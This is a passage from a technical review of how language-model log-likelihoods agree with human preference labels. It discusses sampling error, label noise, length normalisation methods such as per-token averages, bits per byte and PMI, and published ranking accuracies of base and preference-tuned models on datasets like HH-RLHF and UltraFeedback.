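| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Upvotes and time of posting | 50% |
| StackExchange Preferences | Stack Exchange users | Upvotes and selection of an answer | Depends on the number of answers (exact match) |
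| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | Language models | No rater named by Chen and colleagues | 50% |
| AlpacaFarm cross-annotations | Language models | Majority of several raters | 50% without ties |

The synthetic dataset's name suggests that some of its responses come from GPT-J, an older open model. Its labels may simply record which model wrote each response. That would help explain why most models rank over 90% of its pairs correctly after a correction for length, far more than in any other dataset.

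Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, count 648 pairs in AlpacaFarm's released human judgements. This is probably the file that Chen and colleagues used, in which four raters judged each pair. The file is especially useful because its votes, unlike a single label, show how divided the raters were.

### Sampling error

Chen and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 examples from each dataset. If a model would rank a share R of all pairs correctly, the standard error of its score on n independent pairs is

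$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

For R = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0158, or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 3.1 points in each direction, so a score of 52% is compatible with guessing. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs. If the AlpacaFarm file has 648 pairs and about 560 remain after removing ties, its standard error is 2.1 points.

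The uncertainty in a comparison between two models depends on whether they scored the same pairs. Suppose that model A ranks 530 of 1,000 pairs correctly and model B ranks 500. If each had scored a separate random sample, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, and a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. But researchers normally give both models the same pairs, so only the pairs that one model ranks correctly and the other wrongly contribute to the difference.

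McNemar's test, a standard paired test, uses only the remaining pairs. Let b be the number that only A ranks correctly and c the number that only B does. If the models were equally good, b − c would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about √(b + c). With b = 65 and c = 35, the difference of 30 is 3 standard deviations, which is strong evidence that A is better. With b = 265 and c = 235, the same difference is only 1.3 standard deviations. The accuracies are 53% and 50% in both cases, so readers cannot run the test unless the researchers also publish b and c or the result for each pair.

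A tuned model and the model it started from are likely to agree on most pairs, which makes small differences between them easier to detect. Liu and colleagues, who study how to allocate a limited number of human labels, also note that a leaderboard's ranking depends on the errors in the differences between systems, including how those errors vary together. In their experiments, a procedure could estimate individual systems more accurately and still do worse at picking the best one.

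The formulas assume independent pairs, but a conversation in HH-RLHF typically supplies about four comparisons, and each later prompt contains the earlier turns. A sample of 1,000 from the whole dataset will seldom include two comparisons from the same conversation. Anyone who scores the whole dataset should estimate the error by resampling whole conversations, because treating related pairs as independent usually underestimates it.

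### Noisy labels and the highest possible score

More pairs reduce sampling error but do nothing about labels that name the wrong response. Suppose that every pair has a true preference. The label matches it with probability q and the model's ranking matches it with probability p, independently of the label. The model agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong, so its expected accuracy is

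$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.75, this gives 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. A model that gets nine out of ten true preferences right would score 70%, and a perfect model would score 75%. The formula can also be written as

$$A - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2q - 1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which shows that noise shrinks a model's distance from 50%. At q = 0.75 the distance is halved. Noise of this kind cannot push a score from above 50% to below it, as long as labels are right more often than wrong. A score well below 50% needs another explanation, such as response length.

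Nobody can observe q directly, but the rate at which raters agree with each other gives an estimate. If two raters each match the true preference with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Solving for q gives

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}\right)$$

where a is the agreement rate. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that had produced none of the data agreed 77.3% of the time. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports lower rates, which depended on the question. Crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when they gave one overall preference, but on 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone.

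| Raters | Agreement | Estimated q | Expected score of a model with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | 61.65% | 0.74 | 69% |
| HH-RLHF, crowdworkers and researchers | about 63% | 0.75 | 70% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety | 66.53% | 0.79 | 73% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | 69.00% | 0.81 | 75% |
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 72.6% | 0.84 | 77% |
| InstructGPT, separate labellers | 77.3% | 0.87 | 80% |

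The last two columns are calculated from the agreement rates on the assumption that all pairs are equally hard. If some pairs are harder than others, the highest possible score is lower. For example, an agreement rate of 63% could mean that raters are unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the other 74%, because they would then agree on all of the first group and half of the second. The best possible model would also score only 63%, because no model can do better than chance on the second group. For a given agreement rate, the ceiling therefore lies between the rate itself and the estimated q, here between 63% and 75%.

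The HH-RLHF estimate is rougher than the others because it compares two groups that may differ in reliability. If the researchers matched the true preference 85% of the time, the crowdworkers would have matched it only about 69% of the time. But Anthropic removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences, which probably removed many of the noisiest labels.

Independence is also a strong assumption, because the same pairs may be difficult for both models and raters. If half the pairs are easy, with p = 1 and q = 0.95, and half are hard, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.55, the averages are still 0.9 and 0.75, but the expected accuracy is 74% instead of 70%. Shared biases would raise the score too. If a model and its raters both favoured confident-sounding answers, they would agree on pairs where both were wrong.

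Using more raters makes the labels much more reliable. With four independent raters who are each right 75% of the time, 21% of pairs end in a tie, and the majority is right on 94% of the rest. The model with p = 0.9 would then score about 85% on the untied pairs. This calculation again treats all pairs as equally hard. It also assumes that each pair has a true preference, but on many questions people want different things. In that case, the majority label records what most of these raters liked, and the raters who disagreed were not mistaken.

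### Cyclic preferences

A model assigns each response a single likelihood, which puts all the responses to a prompt in one order. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, any such order gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, so the model's accuracy on the cycle cannot exceed 67%. Length normalisation does not help, since it still gives one number per response.

The Bradley-Terry model rules out cycles in the same way. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model implies that about 84% prefer A to C. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the data contain cycles. They built four small datasets of cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They formed the cycles by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. For example, one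 response might beat a second on honesty, the second might beat a third on helpfulness, and the third might beat the first on honesty.

Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of these preferences. Zhang and colleagues' model predicted all of them. It represents each response as a list of numbers rather than one number, and computes the preference between two responses from both lists. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle and is preferred to any response less than half a turn ahead of it. Three points spaced evenly around the circle form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

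These cycles are artificial, so the experiment does not show how often people's preferences are cyclic. Raters who are each consistent can still produce a cycle by majority vote. If one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. But such cycles can rarely occur in the common datasets. HH-RLHF compares two replies at each turn, and a cycle needs at least three responses to one prompt. Labels also cannot form a cycle in datasets that rank several responses by total votes or a rating. Cyclic preferences are therefore unlikely to explain much of the models' low accuracy on these datasets.

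### The size of the gap

Ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. The pair about bath toys, with a gap of 423.4 nats, lowers a model's score as much as the pair about Austria, with a gap of 0.26 nats. Two models could both score 60% even if one needed tiny changes to correct its errors and the other needed enormous ones. The median gap among wrongly ranked pairs would distinguish them.

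The labels lose the same kind of information. A pair on which four raters agreed counts no more than one that split them three to one. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. They train reward models using indirect signs of strength, such as how quickly a person chose. They also propose a separate measure, the Pearson distance correlation, which correlates the absolute difference between the true values with the absolute difference between the predicted ones across randomly chosen pairs of items. A value of 1 means the model has the relative sizes of the differences right, even if it has every direction wrong. Computing it exactly requires the true values, which real preference datasets do not contain.

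The gap between two reward model scores can show how likely raters are to prefer the higher-scoring reply. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward models trained only on helpfulness data were well calibrated, meaning that raters chose the higher-scoring reply about as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the difference between the two scores. A gap in log-likelihood cannot be read this way. In the bath toys example, the rater chose the list, but the formula would give that choice a probability of about 1 in 10^184.

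## Response length and how to correct for it

Each additional token lowers a response's total log-probability, so length probably accounts for most of the gap between the list of bath toys and the much shorter reply about the bath horse.

Suppose a preferred response has 80 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, and the dispreferred response has 50 tokens averaging −2.0. The totals are −120 and −100, so ranking by total log-probability wrongly favors the dispreferred response, which is e^20, or about 485 million, times as probable. Ranking by the average corrects this, because the preferred response has a higher geometric mean probability per token, 0.22 against 0.14.

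Let n be the number of tokens in a response and a the average log-probability with its minus sign removed. The preferred response has the higher total only if

$$\frac{n_w}{n_l} < \frac{a_l}{a_w}$$

In this pair, the left side is 1.6 and the right side is 1.33. With the same average, the preferred response would have ranked first if it had been 66 tokens or shorter.

Length pushes ranking accuracy below 50% only when preferred responses are usually longer. If raters chose without regard to length, length differences would favor the preferred response about as often as the dispreferred one, and accuracy would move towards 50%.

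### How often the preferred response is longer

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) found that the preferred response had fewer characters in 40.3% of about 155,000 human preference pairs. Always ranking the shorter response first would therefore be 40.3% accurate on this pool. The paper also tested methods for selecting the most useful training pairs. When one of them, TracIn, kept only a tenth of the pool, the preferred response was shorter in 80.6% of the remaining pairs, so the same rule would be 80.6% accurate. The effect of length thus depends heavily on how the data is filtered.

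The length difference in HH-RLHF is small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports a mean of 956 characters for preferred entries and 940 for dispreferred ones, a difference of 16 characters, or 2.87 words, and most pairs differ little. These means probably include the earlier conversation, but both entries in a pair share it, so it doesn't affect the difference. At 1.5 to 2 nats per token, three extra words would lower the preferred reply's log-likelihood by roughly 6 to 8 nats on average. That could decide the ranking of a close pair, but it is far less than the gap for the bath toys.

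Longer responses also tend to get higher ratings when people score responses individually. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the same opening prompt, so the analysis could compare one person's ratings of different responses to the same request. Of twelve text features, length had the strongest association with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt. In later turns, where participants compared two replies from the same model, the increase for length was only 1.84 points.

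People in PRISM differed in how long they wanted responses to be. A text search, which missed many indirect requests, found that 24% had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed reply and 7% for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter replies gave length less weight in their ratings. The effect of length may also depend on the medium. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people rated longer responses higher whether they read or heard them, but the estimated effect was about 40% larger for text.

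None of these associations shows that raters reward length for its own sake, since a longer answer often contains more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs generated at different levels of quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Human judges preferred the better output only 66.9% of the time. In a follow-up, the same people judged again with the lengths reversed, but the paper concludes that the results still do not separate length bias from real quality. The evidence of a bias is clearer in medicine, where *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, even when they were no better on the criteria that mattered for safety.

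### The same pair under five scores

Researchers correct for length in several ways. To apply them to the pair of 80- and 50-token responses, suppose that the preferred response has 320 characters and the dispreferred one 250, and that their log-likelihoods without the prompt are −150 and −115. Suppose also that each extra token lowers the log-likelihood by 1.7 nats on average in this dataset.

| Score | Preferred | Dispreferred | Ranked first |
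|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood | −120 | −100 | Dispreferred |
| Average per token | −1.5 | −2.0 | Preferred |
| Average per character | −0.375 | −0.400 | Preferred |
| Total minus the total without the prompt | +30 | +15 | Preferred |
| Total plus 1.7 nats per token | +16 | −15 | Preferred |

All four corrections give the right order here, but they rest on different assumptions, and other pairs would divide them.

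### Average per token

The most common correction divides the total by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens removes the effect of length if tokens are about equally hard to predict in short and long responses, but they usually aren't. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, had Llama 3.1 8B translate, summarise and solve mathematics problems. The model appeared less confident in its longer outputs when judged by the total log-likelihood, but more confident in them when judged by the average. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so the trend in the average did not reflect better translations.

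Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, which trains models on the average instead of the total, found the same tendency in supplied responses. The rank correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.34 for a model trained with SimPO and 0.59 for one trained with DPO. It rose to 0.82 when they removed the division by length from SimPO's training objective. (A correlation of 0 would mean that the average did not rise or fall with length.)

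Part of the reason is that some positions in a text are much harder to predict than others. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, scored long reasoning texts and found that the first token of each step was especially improbable, because the argument could go in many directions from there. In their example, two steps both begin "But again". One has 8 tokens with an average log-probability of −2.15, and the other has 67 tokens with an average of −0.41. Their totals are about −17 and −27, so the short step ranks first by total and the long step ranks first by average. Without the first token, the averages would be about −1.51 and −0.33, so most of the gap would remain. Tokens also became easier to predict towards the end of a response, as the model had more text to go on.

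Long predictable passages can therefore raise the average without improving the answer. If the dispreferred response in the worked pair gains 50 tokens of boilerplate, such as a standard disclaimer, each with a log-probability of −0.2, its total falls from −100 to −110 but its average rises from −2.0 to −1.1. The padded response now ranks above the preferred one on both scores. Recommendation systems that score product titles have a similar problem. After a few tokens, only one title in the catalogue may fit, so the remaining tokens are nearly certain. *LBR* (2026) reports that these "ghost tokens" inflate the averages of titles that contain many of them. An earlier method stopped dividing by length, but substantial length bias remained.

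Wang and colleagues corrected for the hard first tokens either by leaving them out of the average or by using regression to remove the effect of their share of the text. Both versions selected better training data than the comparison method. The corrections are designed for texts with clear steps and may help less with ordinary chat replies.

Averaging can also hide a serious local error, such as an improbable token that gives the wrong dose in a long medical answer. If one token's log-probability drops by 10 nats, the total drops by 10, but the average over 80 tokens drops by only 0.125. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) found that dividing by length nearly always helped to detect errors and unfamiliar inputs in translation and speech recognition. In the exception, the model tended to copy its input, and averaging over a long output could dilute the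 signal from a single token that it had failed to copy.

### Average per byte or character

The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) points out that two models can give every string the same log-likelihood and still get different averages per token. Dividing by the length of the text itself avoids this. *TokEval* (2026) uses bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\log \pi(y \mid x)}{B \ln 2}$$

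where B is the number of bytes in the text and the factor ln 2 converts nats to bits. Lower is better. If every character takes one byte, the worked pair gets 0.54 for the preferred response and 0.58 for the dispreferred one.

According to *Evalita-LLM* (2025), normalizing by bytes or by characters gives nearly the same result for most English text. The results differ for other scripts, because a Russian letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. Most emoji take four, so a reply full of emoji has a larger denominator when normalized by bytes. If the software truncates a response at a maximum length, the byte count B must include only the part it scored, or the response will look more predictable than it is.

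Averaging per character assumes that each character, rather than each token, adds about the same amount to the total. The per-character and per-token averages can rank the same pair differently. If the preferred response had 280 characters instead of 320, its average per character would be −0.429, and it would rank below the dispreferred response at −0.400, even though its tokens and their probabilities would be the same. Predictable passages raise both averages.

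### Subtracting the likelihood without the prompt

Another correction asks how much the prompt raises the probability of the response. It is an estimate of pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x_0)$$

where x_0 is a neutral context. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists an empty string, a marker for the start of a text, or a placeholder such as "Answer:". A stock phrase like "You're welcome" is fairly probable in any conversation, so subtracting its likelihood without the prompt removes much of its advantage. A long response loses many nats in both terms, and most of that loss cancels.

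PMI does not fully cancel the effect of length. *Dual-objective Language Models* writes PMI as a sum over tokens of the log ratio between each token's probability with the prompt and without it. If the prompt makes most tokens slightly more probable, these gains add up over a longer response, so PMI may favour long responses that stay on topic. It should also favour responses that copy the prompt, like the dispreferred one in the pair about Austria, because the copied words are much harder to predict without the prompt.

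The choice of x_0 also affects the result. Chat models are rarely trained on replies with no user message before them, so the probabilities they assign to such replies may be unreliable.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared four scores for 15 base models on ten multiple-choice tests: the uncorrected total, the average per token, the average per character, and PMI. The average per character gave the highest accuracy for all 15 models on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. PMI was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The average per token was seldom the best. These tests have short options and one correct answer, so the results may not carry over to preference pairs. But they show that a researcher could raise a model's accuracy by trying several corrections and reporting the best, which is a reason to choose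 the correction before looking at the labels.

### Matching or modelling length

Researchers can instead keep the total and control for length, most simply by using only pairs whose responses have nearly the same number of tokens. The total and the average then almost always rank the two responses the same way. This works if enough such pairs exist and they resemble the other pairs. HH-RLHF should supply many, since most of its pairs differ little in length. Matching lengths in *JudgmentBench* would be much harder, because the better output was nearly always longer.

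Splitting the results by whether the preferred response is longer or shorter keeps all the data. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures an AI judge's length bias as its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is preferred, minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. If a model's likelihoods ranked 30% of the first group correctly and 80% of the second, its length bias would be −50 points. If the preferred response were longer in 60% of pairs, overall accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. Giving both groups equal weight would raise it to 55%.

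A regression treats length as a covariate, meaning a variable whose effect the analysis estimates and removes. Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line to the relation between score and length, then subtract the score that the line predicts. For log-likelihoods, this amounts to

$$s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + \alpha\,|y|$$

where α is the average cost of one more token. In the worked pair, any α above 0.67 puts the preferred response first.

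The line is only an approximation, and α needs to come from the same model and similar text. The correction can also remove real differences in quality. In experiments by Vashurin and colleagues, longer summaries tended to be slightly better, and longer mathematics solutions were more often wrong. For those tasks, they estimated how quality changed with length and added that trend back, which required separate quality scores. With preference pairs, the only evidence of quality is usually the label the researcher is trying to predict. Using that label to fit the correction would make the test partly circular, unless the researcher fits it on separate pairs.

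### Which score describes the model

Chen and colleagues report both scores in their study of ranking accuracy but doubt that the average has practical meaning. They object that nobody knows how to sample from the length-normalised likelihood. Ordinary sampling follows the sequence likelihood, so a model can rank a pair correctly by the average and still be far more likely to write the dispreferred response.

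Length-normalised likelihoods are also not probabilities, as *MARS* (2024) notes. Dividing them by their sum over all responses up to some maximum length would make them probabilities, but the result would be useless because gibberish would receive almost all the probability. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^376 strings of 80 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. These would dominate the sum even if each had a normalised likelihood of one in a billion, compared with 0.22 for the preferred response in the worked pair.

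Some generation methods do use the average. Beam search extends several partial responses at once and keeps those with the best scores. Meng and colleagues note that the average is a common score for this purpose, and they argue more broadly that it approximates what guides generation. Their argument reasonably describes a system that picks among candidates by their averages, but it does not fit ordinary sampling.

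The stronger case against the unnormalised score is that it may mostly measure length. For a protein language model, which predicts sequences of amino acids, *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) found that each extra position lowered the log-likelihood by about 1.96. Length explained about 75% of the variance. Its share may well be smaller for two replies to one prompt, whose lengths vary less than those of random proteins, but it can still decide the order. The difference between two totals splits exactly into two parts:

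$$\log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} = \bar{a}\,(n_w - n_l) + \bar{n}\,(a_w - a_l)$$

where the bars mark the mean of the pair's two values. For the worked pair, the first part is 1.75 × 30 = 52.5 nats in favour of the dispreferred response, due to length. The second is 65 × (−0.5) = −32.5 nats, due to the preferred response's better average. Length wins by 20.

The sampling objection is also weaker than it seems, because a response's total probability may not show which kind of reply the model usually gives. A model might write a detailed reply 99% of the time, spread evenly over 10^30 different wordings, and otherwise write "You're welcome." The short reply then has a probability of 0.01, and each detailed one has a probability of about 10^-30. Ranking by total probability puts the short reply far above any detailed one, although the model nearly always gives a detailed reply.

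### Reading the two scores together

When the total and the average rank a pair differently, the response with the higher average must have more tokens. So if only the average ranks the pair correctly, the preferred response is longer, and if only the total does, the preferred response is shorter.

Suppose the average and total log-likelihood both rank the preferred response higher for 350 of 1,000 pairs, only the average does for 180, only the total does for 60, and neither does for 410. Accuracy is then 53% with length normalisation and 41% without it. The 12-point difference comes entirely from the 240 pairs on which the scores disagree, and the preferred response is longer in three quarters of these. Chen and colleagues found gaps of 11 to 14 points for four preference-tuned models on AlpacaFarm, so for each model the average must have been right where the total was wrong on at least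 about 11% of pairs.

If accuracy is low using total log-likelihood but higher using the per-token average, length contributes to the low score. The average can still be a biased estimate of how well likelihood follows preference, because it can favor long responses, as raters do. If both accuracies are low, length is a less likely explanation, and the model's token probabilities probably disagree with the labels for other reasons. If accuracy using the average is well above 50%, testing on length-matched pairs can show how much of that agreement remains when neither response is longer.

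## What base and preference-tuned models score

Most published ranking accuracies come from the survey by Chen and colleagues, who scored open models on six preference datasets using both total and average log-likelihood. They mention 16 models in the text but list 14 in the tables. Seven are base models: GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Gemma 7B. Three are supervised fine-tuned: Tulu 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and an SFT version of Zephyr 7B. The other four are preference-tuned: Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, and the DPO versions of Tulu 2 and Zephyr. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the rest from 2023 and early 2024.

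The table below gives the lowest and highest scores among the 14 models. Each dataset contributed a random sample of 1,000 examples, except AlpacaFarm, which is probably smaller.

| Dataset | Chance level | Total log-likelihood | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | 50% | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test | 50% | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training | 50% | 35.1–35.9% | 56.3–60.3% |
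| AlpacaFarm, without ties | 50% | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 50% | 65.9–79.6% | 56.6–95.1% |
| StackExchange Preferences, exact order | Varies | 12.7–22.6% | 28.3–33.2% |
| UltraFeedback, exact order | 4.2% | 1.2–1.8% | 2.1–3.5% |

On HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences and AlpacaFarm, every model does worse than guessing when it ranks responses by total log-likelihood. Dividing the log-likelihood by response length brings the scores on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm close to 50%. Outside the synthetic dataset, preference-tuned models reach 60% only on the training split of Stanford Human Preferences, where Gemma 7B IT scores 60.3% and Llama 2 7B Chat scores 60.0% by this length-averaged measure.

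The totals also vary little between models. On the HH-RLHF test set, GPT-2 scores 46.0% and Mistral 7B, a much larger and newer model, scores 45.8%. All 14 totals lie within 1.2 points of each other. If the models had equal accuracy but each had ranked its own sample of 1,000 pairs, sampling error would typically have spread the scores over about 5 points. The models must therefore be ranking mostly the same pairs correctly. Some property of the pairs seems to determine the order, and response length is the obvious candidate.

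The two splits of Stanford Human Preferences give opposite results after the length correction. By the average, all 14 models score below 50% on the test split and above 50% on the training split. Memorised training data cannot be the main reason, because GPT-2 came out three years before the dataset and still scores 40.6% on the test split and 56.9% on the training split. Length does not fully explain the difference either. If preferred comments were longer more often in the test sample, the total would do worse there, but the average, which tends to favour long responses, should do better, and in fact both did worse. The splits may contain a different mix of Reddit communities. A study that reported only one split would give a misleading impression of how well likelihood follows these votes.

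### The synthetic dataset

On Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, 13 of the 14 models score above 80% by the average, and 11 score above 90%. Mistral 7B reaches 93.5% without preference training, close to the 95.1% of Zephyr's DPO version. Accuracy rises with size among the base models, from 81.5% for GPT-2 to 88.0% for Pythia-1.4B, 90.3% for Pythia-2.8B and 91.9–93.6% for the four larger models.

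If the labels do simply record which language model wrote each response, a base model could do well because the weaker writer's text is less coherent or wanders off the prompt, and next-token training teaches a model to assign such text low probability. HH-RLHF offers fewer such clues. Its responses come from a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, the same model with a reward model picking its best responses, and versions trained with RLHF. Both responses in a pair are usually fluent, and the rater's reason for choosing one may have little to do with how predictable the text is.

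### Why UltraFeedback scores fall below chance

With 1,000 prompts, the standard error at the chance level of 4.2% is 0.6 points. The UltraFeedback totals of 1.2% to 1.8% are too far below chance to be explained by sampling error.

A moderate tendency to prefer the wrong response is enough to produce the UltraFeedback totals. The Mallows model, a standard model of rankings, multiplies the probability of an ordering by a fixed factor for each pair in the wrong order. If the factor is 1, all 24 orders of four responses are equally likely. If it is 1.35, a language model gets the exact order only 1.5% of the time but still ranks 39% of individual pairs correctly. A factor of 1.15 gives 2.7% exact matches and 45% correct pairs. The UltraFeedback totals may therefore reflect about the same pairwise accuracy as the AlpacaFarm totals, where the models score around 40%. If GPT-4 tends to rate longer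 responses higher, length would lower the UltraFeedback totals.

Equal ratings, which the exact-order rule does not cover, could also lower the scores. If Chen and colleagues' code gave such responses the same rank, no model could match the labels on those prompts, because two likelihoods are almost never equal. If 60% of prompts had at least one tie, the chance level would be 1.7% rather than 4.2%, and the average's scores of 2.1% to 3.5% would be above chance. But ties affect the total and the average equally, and the average scores higher for all 14 models, so length must account for at least part of the shortfall.

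### The same models before and after preference training

Three of the preference-tuned models have a clear predecessor in the survey, and the table shows the percentages for each pair. Zephyr and Tulu 2 each appear before and after DPO. Llama 2 appears as a base model and as a chat model, so that comparison also includes supervised fine-tuning.

| Models | HH-RLHF test, total | HH-RLHF test, average | AlpacaFarm, total | AlpacaFarm, average | UltraFeedback, average |
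|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr SFT → DPO | 46.2 → 46.5 | 49.5 → 50.9 | 41.5 → 42.1 | 54.5 → 54.3 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| Tulu 2 → DPO | 46.7 → 46.1 | 51.8 → 51.4 | 41.9 → 42.1 | 53.2 → 53.4 | 2.9 → 2.7 |
| Llama 2 → Chat | 46.3 → 46.2 | 52.1 → 52.0 | 42.1 → 40.2 | 53.0 → 53.4 | 2.7 → 2.5 |

Across all datasets, splits and both scores, there are 48 such comparisons. Accuracy rose in 19, fell in 24 and stayed the same in 5. The largest change was a 2.5-point fall for Llama 2's total on the synthetic dataset. If the two models had scored separate samples, the standard error of that difference would be 1.9 points, so none of the changes clearly exceeds sampling error.

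A paired test might find more significant differences, since the models probably ranked the same pairs. A net loss of 25 pairs out of 1,000 would be significant if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 160 pairs, but the survey does not report the number of disagreements. Even then, chance alone would make about two or three of 48 comparisons significant at the 95% level.

Given the survey's results, preference training is unlikely to have a large effect on scores for these datasets but could have a small one. Zephyr's average on the HH-RLHF test set rose by 1.4 points. If the samples are treated as separate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 6.

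Many of the models' developers have not documented their training data, so some models may have failed to improve on these preferences because they were trained on others. That explanation is weak for UltraFeedback. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports that the Zephyr models and Tulu 2 DPO 7B were trained on UltraFeedback in their last stage. Yet the number of prompts that Zephyr ordered correctly by the average rose only from 27 to 35 in 1,000, and for Tulu 2 it fell from 29 to 27. Exact order is a strict test, though, since DPO trains on pairs of responses.

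The prompt format may also have hidden some improvement, since Chen and colleagues do not mention chat templates when they describe their scoring procedure.

Gemma 7B and Gemma 7B IT form a fourth pair, and two of their differences are far too large to be sampling error. On the synthetic dataset, the average drops from 93.1% to 56.6% while the total barely changes. On StackExchange Preferences, the total drops from 22.4% to 12.8% while the average rises slightly. A real change in how the model ranks responses would be very unlikely to affect the two datasets so differently. Pythia-1.4B, which had no preference training, also has nearly the same total on StackExchange, 12.7%.

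Other Gemma figures contradict each other. On AlpacaFarm, Gemma 7B IT has an average-based accuracy of 55.6% without ties and 15.8% with them. If about 13% of the pairs are tied, as the totals suggest, the untied pairs alone should bring the second figure to about 48%. The summary table comparing preference-tuned models with their theoretical best lists Gemma 7B IT at 54% and 40% on AlpacaFarm, which match the base model's scores rather than its own. These discrepancies look more like scoring or bookkeeping errors than effects of training, so Gemma is best left out of the before-and-after comparison.

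### Fine-tuning on preferred responses

Developers often run supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses before they start preference training. Chen and colleagues did this with several pretrained models and found no significant increase in ranking accuracy, even though the fine-tuning makes good responses more probable.

They do not find this surprising, because the model is trained only on preferred responses. It learns to make text of that kind more probable, but not that one response is better than another. The dispreferred response to the same prompt usually has the same topic, format and tone, so its likelihood rises as well. In an invented example, fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of the preferred response from −150 to −120 and that of the dispreferred one from −130 to −102. The preferred response gains 30 nats and the dispreferred one gains 28, so the gap shrinks only from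 20 to 18 and the dispreferred response is still more likely.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) compared models trained only to imitate good behaviour with preference models, which learn from pairs to give the better response a higher score. The preference models did much better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as choosing the better of two summaries. The two differed little on tasks with a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether code passes its tests. Imitation thus seems to work less well mainly when both responses are acceptable and one is somewhat better, as in many pairs in preference datasets.

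### Earlier tests of likelihood

Askell and colleagues also used likelihood to test models that had received no preference training. They wrote about 50 comparisons for each of four categories (helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category) and checked whether models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters scored the better response higher. The score was pointwise mutual information, which is the response's log-likelihood given the prompt minus its log-likelihood without the prompt. They chose it over the total or average log-likelihood because it tends to be useful when responses differ greatly in length, and they report that it made a significant difference to the results.

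Larger models were somewhat more accurate overall, even with no special prompt. Putting 14 sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before each question improved accuracy further. The model's weights stayed the same, so how well likelihood agrees with a preference depends partly on the text before the response. When a base model is given only a question, nothing indicates that the reply should come from a careful assistant.

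The positive result is hard to compare with the survey's scores. The researchers wrote the pairs themselves and presumably had a clear view of which response was better, while a crowdworker's choice can be nearly random. They also did not try to separate good values from ability, so a larger model may have done better simply because it knew more. The models scored highest on honesty, which the researchers found ironic because the same models made things up in conversation.

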